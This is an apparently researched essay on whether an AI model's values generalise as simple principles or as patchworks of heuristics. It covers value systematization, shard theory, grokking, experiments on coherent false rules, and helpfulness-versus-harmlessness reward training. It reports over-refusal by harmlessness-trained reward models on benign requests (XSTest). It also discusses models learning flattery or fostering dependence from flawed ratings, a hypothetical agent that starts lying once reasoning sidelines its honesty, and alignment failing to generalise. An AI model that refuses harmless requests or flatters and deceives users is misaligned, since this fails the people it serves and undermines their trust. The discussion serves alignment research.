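Critics object that a shorter description of a goal needn't describe a simpler goal. Suppose an AI's goal is to choose 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 from the numbers one to ten. Once it learns what an even number is, it can store that goal in fewer bits, but it will make the same choices as before. Greater intelligence may also bring more goals. A dog wants more things than a paramecium does, and a mathematician wants to prove theorems that most people couldn't state. The total complexity of an agent's goals could rise even as each one took fewer bits to store.

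Ngo replies that many goals don't survive a change of concepts so neatly. In *Coalitional agency*, a later post in the 2024 series, he gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he stops believing in souls and heaven, he can keep the goal only by working out what he would do if they existed. He would do better to drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while alive.

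Harmlessness seems to fall between these examples. Harm still exists on closer study, unlike the believer's heaven, but it has no definition as precise as that of "even number". A model that learns to distinguish possible misuse from likely misuse has to determine which of the two its old aversion covered. This lends some support to Ngo's reply, because better concepts would change the value as well as shorten its description.

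Ngo conceded more to the objection about speed. An agent that stored only a few deep principles would need time to derive everything else from them. A park ranger who learns evolutionary theory could forget many facts about animals and work them out again later, but remembering them is much more useful. The theory still gives the ranger's knowledge a structure and helps with animals that are new to the park. Ngo therefore replaced the first premise with the weaker claim that intelligence makes representations more *systematic*, with simple principles at the top from which the rest could be derived. Under this premise, an assistant could keep thousands of quick habits for familiar requests and use a principle only for unfamiliar ones, so tests on familiar requests might detect only the habits.

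Another objection is that an agent that values X, Y and Z has no clear reason to start caring about W, a simpler value it discovers that generates all three. It could use W as a shortcut in planning and still check the results against X, Y and Z. A commenter on *Value systematization* imagines an agent that has a perfect model of the world and loves two people. The agent might promote economic growth because growth is good for them, but it would never come to value the economy, or humanity, for its own sake.

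Ngo agrees about that agent, but replies that real agents have imperfect models of the world, so their values are often unclear. Before Darwin, people had a vague idea, mixed up with theology, that organisms suited their surroundings. Darwin's theory not only summarised this idea but also showed that it didn't quite make sense. Likewise, an agent may find that its values give no answer to questions such as what counts as lying. It can keep those values and put up with the gaps, or adopt a clearer value and accept that some of the old ones will change.

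This reply explains why an agent might choose to systematize its values, but a trained model doesn't control most of its own training. Gradient descent could merge X, Y and Z even if the model had no reason to want that. The commenter doubts that it would, because the evidence for systematization comes from people doing moral philosophy, which looks nothing like gradient descent. That is a fair criticism of the evidence, but it doesn't show that gradient descent couldn't systematize values too.

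A third objection is that an agent could add up the utilities of its conflicting values, as the first section proposed, and so would not need to systematize them. It could even delete a value that the others always outweigh, without adopting a broader one. Ngo replies that the rules people actually follow can support conflicting lines of reasoning without supplying agreed utilities to add. For example, many people would pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley from five people to one but would refuse to push a man in front of it, even though they believe there is no moral difference between using a lever and using their hands.

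Both sides have a point about assistants. A network always produces some answer, so its behaviour never has the kind of gap that troubles a philosopher. But we can predict that answer with a weighted sum only if the model already has usable estimates of help and harm for the new case. If training never settled whether some action counts as harm, we can't predict what the model will do from the sum's weights alone.

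An agent whose rules conflict can also decide which rule wins in that particular situation and remember the decision as an exception. A second commenter compares this to chess, where players start by learning what each piece is worth and, by the time they are experts, have learned so many exceptions that the original values hardly matter. If moral skill develops the same way, learning will make values more detailed and more dependent on context, as the patchwork account predicts.

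### Shards and coalitions

The main theoretical support for the patchwork account is shard theory, Pope and Turner's explanation of human values. In the example from CHAI's summary, a person sees a friend smile, and the brain's reward system activates. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a "friendship shard", which influences decisions in situations like those in which it formed. Pope and Turner compare most shards to thermostats rather than to little agents with plans.

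If a language model's values formed in this way, praise for declining a weapons question would strengthen the computations that produced the refusal, which would then activate again in similar chats. They might not activate at all when harm arises in an unfamiliar setting. But the theory doesn't require shards to stay that narrow. *shard theory is it true for humans*, a 2024 critique, accepts that much human learning, including conditioning, depends on context, but objects that shard theory leaves out top-down influences, which may make value learning less local. For example, a person who has decided to become more honest can act on that decision in situations where nobody has ever rewarded her for honesty.

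Ngo is sympathetic to shards but thinks their supporters underestimate how much the balance among them can change. He describes shards as negotiating with each other, which may produce coalitions that leave some shards with almost no power. For example, someone might value honesty for its own sake, become a utilitarian, conclude that honesty matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever it seems useful. He is sceptical when people appeal to shards to argue that AI is unlikely to be dangerous, because a model might have a good honesty shard after training and later reasoning could leave that shard with no influence.

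*Coalitional agency* develops the idea of negotiation and moves Ngo further from extreme simplification. He assumes that goals act as subagents that protect their own interests, and that an agent also has a higher-level goal of making its goals systematic, which has to bargain with the others. Extreme simplification happens only in the limiting case where this higher-level goal has overwhelming bargaining power. Otherwise the outcome depends heavily on where the agent started, because an early, unsophisticated goal can secure influence that it keeps after the agent becomes much more capable. Ngo concedes that subagents with this much awareness are "even more speculative" than AIs with it, and less plausible the simpler the subagents are.

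Bargaining also needn't lead to fixed weights. Suppose two goals each score an outcome from 0 to 1, and an agent can choose A, which scores 1 and 0, B, which scores 0 and 1, or a coin toss between them. With equal fixed weights, all three options have an expected value of 0.5. But if the agent follows a simple bargaining rule and maximises the *product* of the two expected scores, A and B each get 0 and the coin toss gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The agent then strictly prefers the toss to either of its possible results, which no fixed weighting of the two scores can produce. Ngo takes inspiration here from the mathematician Scott Garrabrant, who argues that a bargain between agents may reasonably violate the standard axioms of expected utility. A model with values of this kind would behave consistently without having a constant exchange rate between its goals.

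### Does simplicity favour alignment?

Even if values become simpler, they may not be the ones developers wanted. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares coined the term "sharp left turn" for the worry that an AI's capabilities will generalize to new domains while its alignment does not. The argument is that two things help capabilities generalize but don't help values, even though the same bias towards simplicity operates on both.

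Almost any training makes a model more capable, even training with mistakes in it. A developer who meant to teach a model weather records and gave it the Spanish Wikipedia by accident would still end up with a more knowledgeable model. Mistakes in teaching values bring no similar benefit. If raters reward agreeable answers more than sincere ones, an agreeable model fits their judgements best. A model that sincerely wanted what its developers intended would sometimes score worse, so training would favour a different model.

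False beliefs also produce errors that can lead a model to correct them. Suppose a quirk in the data teaches a model that logarithms usually begin with the digit 2. When it later designs a bridge, its calculations will be inconsistent, giving it a strong reason to look for the error. But suppose flawed ratings have taught it to be kind to people and also to make them dependent on it. If it notices the second desire, no failed calculation will reveal a problem. It can judge the desire only by the values it already has, so it might reject the desire, reject kindness, or merge the two into something new. People judge their evolved impulses in a similar way. They try to calm the adrenaline that spoils their exam results, but few see contraception as a fault, although it defeats the reproductive purpose for which sexual desire evolved.

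On the fixed-tradeoff account, experience can improve a model's estimate of how much harm an answer will do, which is a belief, but doesn't change the exchange rate between objectives, which is a value. A more capable model should therefore apply the same exchange rate to better estimates, and some of its mistakes should disappear without further training. If the model has instead learned a slightly wrong general rule, better knowledge may only help it apply that rule more effectively.

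The argument doesn't show that the simplest value that fits the training is bad, though. One reason for more optimism is that human values may be simpler than they look, if a modest number of inborn signals steer what people learn to want. A model could learn ten underlying factors from far fewer examples than it would need to learn a thousand. But a short list of signals doesn't guarantee simple values, because people's values also depend on what they experience as they learn. For the same reason, a simple reward can produce complicated values in a network trained on complicated data.

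How simple a value is, like how long a rule is, also depends on what the learner already has. Ngo uses this point to argue against squiggle maximizers. Even a superintelligence would think in concepts at many levels, Ngo argues, and "human flourishing" might be nearly as simple in those terms as "power". According to Anthropic's *persona selection model* (February 2026), pretraining teaches a network to simulate many characters, and later training refines one of them, the Assistant. If one of those characters is already what developers want, later training may need to do little more than select it, and the bias towards simplicity would then favour alignment. Anthropic leaves open whether later training also gives models goals of their own, separate from any character. It also expects that longer and more intensive training could make models less like characters, and notes that developers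 already scaled up this training substantially during 2025.

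## Small-model experiments: rules, memorised cases and heuristics

It is hard to check whether a model has simplified its values, because nobody can write down in advance what the simplified values should be. In arithmetic, researchers know the correct rule before training starts, so they can check whether a network learned that rule, memorised its training examples or learned something in between.

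### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers to complete partly filled tables of modular arithmetic. Addition modulo 97 works like a clock with 97 hours, so 90 + 10 comes to 3. When trained on half the table for modular division, a network answered almost every training question correctly within about 1,000 steps but failed on the other half. It needed close to a million steps to do equally well there. The researchers called this delayed generalization *grokking*.

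Once a network has fitted its examples, the training loss does little to change it further. Weight decay, the penalty on large parameters, still pushes the network towards solutions that produce the right answers with smaller parameters. A rule that covers the whole table can do this with smaller parameters than a long list of memorised entries. Power and colleagues found weight decay to be one of the most effective ways to make their networks generalize from less data.

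Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out in 2023 what such a network had learned. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113, then took its computation apart. To add a and b, the network does roughly this:

1. It places each number on a circle by computing cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies w.
2. It combines them with the school identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar one for the sine.
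3. It scores each possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. Adding the scores from several frequencies widens the gap between the correct answer and the near misses.

The network began learning the general rule long before its test accuracy suddenly jumped. It memorised its examples in about the first 1,400 passes through the data, then gradually built the circular algorithm over the next 8,000, while its test accuracy stayed poor. Accuracy rose only when weight decay removed the memorised answers. For a long time, the network contained both the rule and the memorised cases, which interfered with its answers to new questions, so those answers alone would not have revealed the rule.

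Later work has confirmed the main finding but shown that the rest is more complicated. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that modest changes to the architecture can produce a different algorithm for the same sums, and that some networks run several algorithms in parallel. Vikrant Varma and colleagues (2023) showed that a network that has grokked can go back to memorising if it continues training on too small a part of the table. Other researchers have produced grokking without weight decay, so weight decay isn't the only possible cause.

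The setting is also very unlike assistant training. Every label in the table follows from one short rule, and the network sees the same few thousand examples over and over.

### Scattered errors and a consistent false rule

Training data for language models often gives conflicting answers to the same question. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested which answer a network learns to favour. The training text contained 5,000 mathematics problems in multi-step arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared once with a correct worked solution and once with a wrong one.

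In the random-error condition, a program replaced a step with a plausible miscalculation, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11 instead of 2x + 15. In the coherent-error condition, every wrong solution to a given type of problem made the same mistake. Wrong solutions to bracket-expansion problems, for instance, always used a(b + c) = ab + c instead of ab + ac. Krestnikov trained GPT-2-style transformers with 3.5 to 86 million parameters from scratch on each text and tested them on new problems.

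The first version of the paper relied on pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigns a higher probability to the correct solution than to one particular wrong solution. The largest model reached about 85% with random errors but only 51%, about chance, with coherent errors.

The revised version shows that pair accuracy exaggerates the difference. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the correct answer and 7.5% to each of eight wrong answers. The correct answer wins every pairwise comparison, even though the model puts 60% of its probability on wrong answers. Krestnikov therefore listed all the wrong answers the random process could have produced and measured the correct answer's share of the total probability. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%.

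| Parameters | Random errors: pair accuracy | Random errors: share on the correct answer | Coherent errors: pair accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 44.5% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 45.8% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 51.0% |

(There is only one wrong answer per problem in the coherent condition, so pair accuracy is not inflated there.)

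At 86 million parameters, the advantage of the truth over random errors falls from 37 points above chance to 9. When the training text contained no errors, the largest model scored 99.7% on this measure, but the 3.5-million-parameter model scored only 64.1% because it hadn't learned the mathematics well enough. The low shares of the smaller models therefore don't mean that they preferred errors.

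A coherent falsehood can compete with the truth because a model can learn it as a rule and apply it to a problem it has never seen. Random miscalculations follow no rule, so on a new problem the model spreads its probability over many possible errors, and the correct answer is more likely than any one of them. When the models wrote their own solutions, the 86-million-parameter models trained with random errors factored expressions correctly 70.4% of the time, against 38.3% for those trained with coherent errors. On differentiation, the figures were 79.5% and 56.5%.

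Krestnikov's original explanation was description length. Scattered errors each need a separate entry, whereas a consistent false rule takes about as few bits to state as the true one. If that were the whole explanation, adding more false rules and choosing one at random for each problem should have favoured the correct answer, because it lengthens the false description. Pair accuracy did rise, from 47% with one false rule to 78% with two. But in the revised analysis the correct answer's share stayed at 48% with two rules and fell to 39% with ten. Lengthening the false system in four steps didn't favour the correct answer either. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim that these experiments measure an effect of compression, and now offers compression only as a possible interpretation.

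A later control suggests that whether the model can *predict* the error matters more. The wrong product of a and b was ab plus a number from a fixed table of ten, selected by a digit in the problem. The share on the correct answer dropped below half. When the choice depended on two or three digits, the models learned it less well and the share returned to about half. Krestnikov doesn't consider this conclusive, because the models still gave the correct answer a higher probability than the particular false one, and the lower share might only reflect less confidence in the truth.

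The contrast between random and coherent errors also depends on the training set-up. After less than one pass through a larger text, an 86-million-parameter network trained with random errors gave the correct answers a share of only 45.5%. Models built on the newer Qwen3 design reached 56.8% at 418 million parameters, while a GPT-2-style model of nearly the same size stayed close to 50%. An attempt to measure this share in Wikipedia text with swapped names failed because even a model trained on the unaltered text scored under 6%.

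When Krestnikov varied the proportions of true and false solutions in the training data, the smallest model followed whichever coherent system was more common. It preferred the correct answer in 27.8% of pairs when 60% of the solutions were false, and in 9.6% when 80% were false. It had learned two compact rules and kept both without merging them, and the balance between them depended on how common each was in training. This resembles the fixed-tradeoff account more than the general-rule account, although competing answers to a sum aren't competing objectives.

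Consistent mistakes in preference data are therefore more dangerous than scattered ones. With four random errors for every correct solution in the training data, the 86-million-parameter model still gave the correct answer a 36.1% share, above the 20% that frequency alone would predict. Occasional misclicks by annotators may do little damage, but annotators who regularly reward flattery supply a second rule, which a model can learn as easily as the intended one.

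A model may keep a false rule even when its training text includes evidence against it. An earlier version of the paper added observations to the training text, such as a prediction of 40 items followed by a count of 50. The smallest model still preferred the correct mathematics only about 49% of the time. The false rule was consistently wrong in the same way, so the model could learn the difference between prediction and count as another rule.

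### Measuring compression inside language models

Krestnikov varied the training text and inferred from the answers what the networks had learned. *Learning is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) instead measured compression in networks' internal representations. It treats pretraining as *lossy* compression, which saves space by permanently discarding some information. A JPEG image, for example, drops slight variations in colour that people rarely notice. On this view, a language model should discard whatever doesn't help it predict the text that follows.

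The researchers compare two quantities, both in terms of mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. *Complexity* is the information that a model's representations retain about the preceding text, and *expressivity* is the information they carry about the text to come. A model is close to optimal compression when the ratio of expressivity to complexity is close to 1, so that it keeps little information without a use in prediction. (Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplified limit, and that the true one may require more complexity.)

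To estimate these quantities, Conklin and colleagues pass 10,000 samples of web text through a model and scale each internal vector to the same length, so that only its direction matters. They compare that direction with 100 random reference directions and assign the vector mostly to the closest ones. The more evenly the vectors spread over the reference directions, the higher the entropy, or uncertainty, of the representations. They repeat the calculation separately for each input token, or word fragment, to find how much of that entropy the token accounts for. They do the same for output tokens and for short sequences, then average over all the layers.

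The researchers followed OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from many stages of training. The 7-billion-parameter model first gained information about upcoming text. When its prediction loss began to level off, it slowly discarded information about the input and moved towards the limit. The 32-billion-parameter model did the same. The 1-billion-parameter model also gained information about upcoming text at first, but then fluctuated and drifted away from the limit. Its size alone may not explain this drift, because a 1.4-billion-parameter model from another family compressed better after training on less than a tenth as much text.

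The measure also predicts performance to some extent. Across 47 open models, the ratio of expressivity to complexity had a correlation of 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, compared with 0.08 for expressivity alone. This fits the idea that a model does better when it discards information it doesn't need, but doesn't establish cause. The 47 models come from only six families, and a developer with good data and methods might improve both compression and scores.

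Conklin and colleagues' measure of preference information is more relevant to assistants. It captures how well a model's representations distinguish answers that people preferred from those they rejected. It correlated with the average benchmark score (0.76) and with how well models followed precise instructions (0.39), which the compression ratio didn't predict at all. However, the preferred answers were often more correct or more relevant, so the measure covers much more than helpfulness and harmlessness.

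Conklin, in *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, an essay accompanying the paper, suggests that training on preferences reorganises a model around a new goal and pushes out information that helps only with continuing text. The changes measured in the paper were more modest. Preference information was consistently higher after this training in Llama models, but among Gemma models only the latest generation showed a clear increase, and overall complexity barely changed. Pretraining seems to do most of the compressing, and later training adjusts what is already there.

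We can't tell which rule a model follows from these numbers or from excess description length. Conklin explains generalization by similarity. When a model discards detail, similar cases move closer together, and the model can use what it learned from them to handle a new prompt. This can work very well for requests like those in training, even if the model has learned no general principle.

### Correct sums without an algorithm

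Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated how ordinary pretrained language models do arithmetic. They studied Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J on short prompts such as "226 − 68 =", which the models had to answer without written working.

To find which components produce the answer, the researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced a single component's output with its output from a different sum, and measured how much the answer shifted. In Llama3-8B, the components they identified accounted for 96% of the model's performance on sums it got right. Within the middle and later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough.

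Most of these neurons respond to simple patterns. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Others respond when a number falls within a certain interval, or when both numbers are odd. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to one of these patterns, although it required only a 60% overlap and the researchers had chosen the categories by looking at the neurons. They called the model's way of doing arithmetic a "bag of heuristics".

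This is close to the patchwork account, and it shows how accurate a patchwork can be. The model needs enough overlapping heuristics to answer correctly, and no single neuron carries out the whole of subtraction. Roughly 45% of the neurons important for each operation were unique to it, so the model doesn't rely on one shared procedure for all four.

The result differs from grokking, and so does the training. Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics early in pretraining that gradually developed into the final set, and no general algorithm replaced them. Sums make up a small part of ordinary text, and a model can predict most of that text without an exact procedure for them. The finding doesn't extend to everything a language model does with numbers, because a current model that writes out each step or runs a program can follow a procedure that its neurons don't carry out in one pass.

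### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

A network can also predict well without learning the deeper rule if its task doesn't require it. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer to predict the next positions of planets in orbits simulated with Newton's laws, and asked whether it had discovered Newtonian mechanics. Its predictions were accurate even for solar systems it had never seen.

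The researchers then fine-tuned the model on a small number of examples to predict the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. Under Newton's law, that force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. A model that already represented orbits in terms of those quantities should have learned this quickly, but the transformer predicted the forces poorly. When the researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its predictions, the result made no physical sense and was different for each sample of solar systems.

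The model may have missed Newton's law because orbits can be predicted without it. In the 17th century Johannes Kepler predicted them very accurately from geometric patterns, decades before Newton explained them. Because the simulation left out the pull of the planets on each other, Kepler's ellipses would have described nearly all the data the model was given. But this would not explain why the laws it used for force varied with the data. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model had pieced together heuristics for particular tasks.

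Their general method, an *inductive bias probe*, tests how a model generalises from a small amount of new data. In the simplest version, the researchers take a system with known states, such as the positions on a board, and randomly label each state 0 or 1. They fine-tune the model on a few labelled examples, check its predictions for the rest, and repeat the process with many random labellings. If the model relies on the true states, it should give the same label to two inputs that lead to the same state, and often give different labels to inputs that lead to different states. Both checks are necessary because a model that gave every input the same label would pass the first.

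Vafa and colleagues applied the probe to models trained on the board game Othello. Earlier research had shown that the board position can be read from such a model's internal activity. But on new tasks, the models tended to treat different positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves, which the models had been trained to predict. A network can therefore contain information about the true state without using it to handle a new case, so finding a "harm" signal inside an assistant does not show that the signal controls the assistant's decisions.

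### From arithmetic to values

These experiments produced both general rules and patchworks of heuristics, and the training task helps explain which. Filling in the missing part of a modular addition table requires the rule for addition, and weight decay penalises the rule less than the memorised entries. Predicting an orbit doesn't require the law of gravity, nor does predicting web text require an exact method for subtraction. An assistant's training is more likely to produce a general principle if the examples include many cases that habits close to that principle would get wrong. Fine-tuning on harmful answers in one narrow subject can also cause harmful behaviour well beyond that subject, a result known as emergent misalignment.

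But helpfulness and harmlessness have no equivalent of the law of gravity to compare a model with. Annotators might apply a shared principle, weigh help against harm at a fairly steady rate, or decide differently from one subject to the next. If they weigh the two at a steady rate, the true rule is itself a fixed tradeoff. Researchers could remove the uncertainty by generating labels from a rule they chose, but this would show only what a network does with that kind of label, not which kind human annotators produce.

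## Training on helpfulness and harmlessness together

Developers know the formula they use in training, although nobody knows exactly how annotators weigh help against harm. If a model applies a fixed tradeoff to new cases, the weights in that formula are the obvious source.

### The weighted objective

Take one prompt and a possible answer y. Let r_h(y) be the answer's helpfulness score and r_s(y) its harmlessness score (the s stands for safety). Let π(y) be the probability that the model writes y, and π₀(y) the probability that it would have done so before this stage of training. Training with fixed weights looks for the probabilities that maximise the average, over the model's own answers, of

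w_h r_h(y) + w_s r_s(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y)).

The last term penalizes departures from the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over answers, the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2025) gives the usual version of this objective, with a single reward instead of the weighted sum.

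The best policy follows in three steps:

1. Write r(y) for the weighted score w_h r_h(y) + w_s r_s(y). The quantity to maximise is the sum over all answers of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y))], and the probabilities must add up to 1.
2. At the maximum, moving a little probability from one answer to another gains nothing, so r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) has the same value for every answer. Solving for π gives π*(y) = π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1.
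3. Dividing the result for answer A by the result for answer B removes Z, and taking logarithms gives

log [π*(A)/π*(B)] = log [π₀(A)/π₀(B)] + (w_h Δh + w_s Δs) / β.

Δh is how much more helpful A is than B, and Δs is how much more harmless it is.

Suppose the weights are 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and β is 0.1. Answer A is one point more helpful than B and two points less harmless. The weighted difference is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, and dividing by β gives −2. Training multiplies the odds of A against B by e^−2, or about 0.14. If the starting model was four times as likely to write A as B, the trained model is almost twice as likely to write B as A. To keep its original odds, A would have to be 1.33 points more helpful than B, because the weights make each point of harmlessness worth two-thirds of a point of helpfulness.

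The result depends heavily on β. With β = 1, the odds between the same two answers would change by a factor of only 0.82. Bai and colleagues used 0.001, which would nearly eliminate A in this example. Real training stops long before it reaches that optimum, so the formula describes the direction in which the objective pushes a model but may not describe the final model.

### From training prompts to new ones

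The formula applies to each prompt separately. It determines the optimal odds between any two answers to a training prompt, but a network could produce those odds either by weighing help against harm or by sorting requests into types. The objective doesn't favor either method, and they may produce different odds on unfamiliar prompts.

Even a network that had learned the weighting perfectly might not show a constant exchange rate in its answers. The weights control how much training changes the odds of one answer over another, so the final odds also depend on the starting model's odds. Those vary from prompt to prompt for reasons unrelated to help or harm, such as how common a phrase is in ordinary text. Recovering the weights from a trained model's behaviour would therefore require comparing its odds with the starting model's.

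The scores are also estimates from reward models, which the assistant can't use after training. In an unfamiliar setting, it has only its own estimate of what would help or harm.

Some datasets contain little information about how to trade helpfulness against harmlessness. When Chehbouni and colleagues sorted the Anthropic data by topic, the helpfulness and harmlessness halves shared only generic talk between user and assistant. The helpfulness half covered subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, and the harmlessness half covered digital piracy, relationships and alcohol. Few pairs in such data would show how much help an annotator is willing to give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

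Training on these data also changes behaviour that neither objective covers explicitly. Li and colleagues trained four models of 1.4 to 7 billion parameters on the Anthropic data, first on the preferred answers and then with reinforcement learning or a related method. The share of immoral acts the models failed to recognise fell from 56.8% to about 40%. But the share of stereotypes about social groups that they agreed with rose from under 40% to over 80%, and their accuracy on a test of truthfulness fell by a quarter on average. A model with a broad aversion to harm should have agreed with fewer stereotypes. Li and colleagues suspect that the helpfulness examples taught the models to agree with users. Most of the increase in agreement with stereotypes came from imitating preferred answers, before the reward had any influence, so it is stronger evidence about the effect of the examples than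 about the weights given to the two objectives.

### Harmlessness as a limit

Some developers set a limit on harm and maximise helpfulness within it. *Safe RLHF*, from Peking University, was an early method of this kind for language models. Its researchers trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm, whose score is positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. They then looked for the policy with

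the highest average reward, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0,

where d adjusts how strict the limit is. To solve this, they used a Lagrange multiplier λ, which turns the limit into a penalty:

average reward − λ × (average cost + d).

Training alternates between updating the model to raise this quantity and updating λ. If the answers are still too harmful on average, λ rises and harm is penalized more heavily. Once they are comfortably within the limit, λ falls and helpfulness counts for relatively more. The tradeoff between the two objectives therefore changes throughout training. The researchers applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter model in three rounds and reported that it handled the conflict better than a fixed ratio did.

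A model can end up with a fixed tradeoff even if the multiplier λ changes during training. In the ideal case, λ settles at some value, and the final policy is the one that fixed weights of 1 on helpfulness and λ on harmlessness would have produced. Developers choose fixed weights directly, but when they set a limit on harm instead, the value of λ depends on the training prompts. More hostile prompts make the limit harder to meet, so λ settles higher and the model becomes less helpful wherever helpfulness and harmlessness conflict.

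The limit is also weak because it applies only to the average cost across answers. The researchers first applied it to every answer, but found that impractical. If 99 answers each have a cost of −1 and one has a cost of 90, the average is −0.09, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that the method doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model meets even the average limit, and proposes a method with a guarantee that holds with high probability. Other papers have changed the multiplier. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) returns to a fixed penalty, while *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies the tradeoff as the model writes each answer, without changing the model's parameters, so the model doesn't learn the exchange rate.

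### Reward models trained on one objective or both

Tanwar and Atanasova measured the effect of training a single reward model on both helpfulness and harmlessness. They started from six small language models, three sizes each of SmolLM2 and the older GPT-2. From each, they trained a helpfulness model, a harmlessness model and a mixed model on the corresponding parts of the Anthropic data. They repeated this with three random seeds, for 54 reward models in all.

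Tanwar and Atanasova tested the models on RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench, three benchmarks in which a reward model must score the best answer above one or more worse ones. They counted 17 of the tasks as tests of helpfulness (including chat, mathematics and following instructions) and eight as tests of harmlessness. The table gives the percentage of correct choices, averaged over the six starting models.

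| Test | Harmlessness model | Helpfulness model | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight harmlessness tasks | 70.8 | 30.5 | 60.6 |
| XSTest, should refuse | 98.7 | 11.5 | 86.1 |
| XSTest, should answer | 5.8 | 91.4 | 63.9 |
| All 17 helpfulness tasks | 43.9 | 51.3 | 50.3 |
| AlpacaEval (Hard) | 15.9 | 95.6 | 94.2 |
| LLMBar (Adversarial Neighbor) | 74.3 | 23.5 | 21.4 |

The mixed model scores about ten points lower than the harmlessness model on harmlessness tasks and about one point lower than the helpfulness model on helpfulness tasks. Tanwar and Atanasova attribute the shortfall to interference between the two objectives. They also calculated *retention*, which is how often the mixed model was right in cases where at least one single-objective model was right. It averaged 62% on harmlessness tasks and 57% on helpfulness tasks. Even when the mixed model chose correctly, the gap between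 its scores was smaller, which would give a language model in training a weaker signal.

The single-objective models are a misleading standard, though. XSTest contains dangerous requests and also harmless ones that merely sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. In both groups, the harmlessness model preferred the refusal almost every time and the helpfulness model nearly always preferred the answer, so neither had learned to tell the groups apart. The mixed model had at least partly learned to do so, since it was right on 86% of one group and 64% of the other. Retention has the same weakness. If one model always favours refusing and the other always favours answering, one of them is always right, and retention equals the mixed model's accuracy.

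On tests of helpfulness, the harmlessness model did far better than the helpfulness model on all four adversarial parts of LLMBar, although it had trained on no helpfulness comparisons. In these parts, the wrong answer looks good but doesn't do what the instruction asked, often because it responds to a similar instruction. The harmlessness model also scored higher on a test of staying on topic, 37.3% to 20.6%.

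A simple tradeoff doesn't predict this result. If helpfulness were one quantity that a reward model estimates and weighs, a model trained only to recognise it should score highest on every test of it. Tanwar and Atanasova suggest that harmlessness training makes a reward model more robust against superficially helpful answers. But the harmlessness model scored only 44.4% on the ordinary part of LLMBar, where guessing would give 50%, and far lower on AlpacaEval. A model that had learned to check whether an answer follows the instruction should have done well on both.

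A simpler explanation is that the helpfulness model may have learned to score full, polished answers higher, and the harmlessness model to score them lower. Polished answers are usually better in AlpacaEval but often worse in adversarial LLMBar, so a model that marked down polish would do badly on the first test and well on the second. The training data could easily teach a model to do this, since Chehbouni and colleagues found that many of the preferred answers in the harmlessness half were nonsensical or failed to understand the question. On this explanation, neither model learned a general principle, and the apparent conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness comes partly from how the models score surface features.

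### Whether the tension shrinks with scale

Bai and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, on mixtures of comparisons that ranged from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, keeping the total number constant. Models trained on only one kind did much worse than chance on the other, whatever their size. When trained on both kinds, larger models did better at both objectives and depended less on the exact proportions, just as they had been less sensitive to the weight on harmlessness.

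They found no such tension when they added a different skill. Large reward models trained on both the assistant data and comparisons of summaries did as well on each as models trained only on that one. Having two objectives is therefore not enough to cause interference; they also have to reward opposite things in cases the model can't easily tell apart.

Tanwar and Atanasova's results provide a more recent check, but only on small models. The first column of figures below gives the average accuracy of the two single-objective models, each on its own half of the held-out Anthropic comparisons, minus the mixed model's accuracy on those comparisons. The other two columns give the mixed model's XSTest scores.

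| Starting model | Shortfall on held-out comparisons | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2, 135 million | 6.1 points | 69.7% | 66.1% |
| SmolLM2, 360 million | 4.0 points | 89.6% | 67.3% |
| SmolLM2, 1.7 billion | 1.0 point | 98.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-2 small | 4.8 points | 80.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-2 medium | 3.5 points | 90.5% | 59.6% |
| GPT-2 large | 5.9 points | 88.1% | 59.7% |

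In the SmolLM2 family, the shortfall nearly disappears as the models get larger. The largest model is much better than the smallest at recognising requests it should refuse, and does no worse on requests it should answer. The GPT-2 family shows no such trend. The medium model is better than the small one on requests it should refuse but worse on requests it should answer, and the large model does no better than the medium one. GPT-2 large has about twice as many parameters as the middle SmolLM2 model but a larger shortfall, so what a model learned in pretraining probably matters as well as its size.

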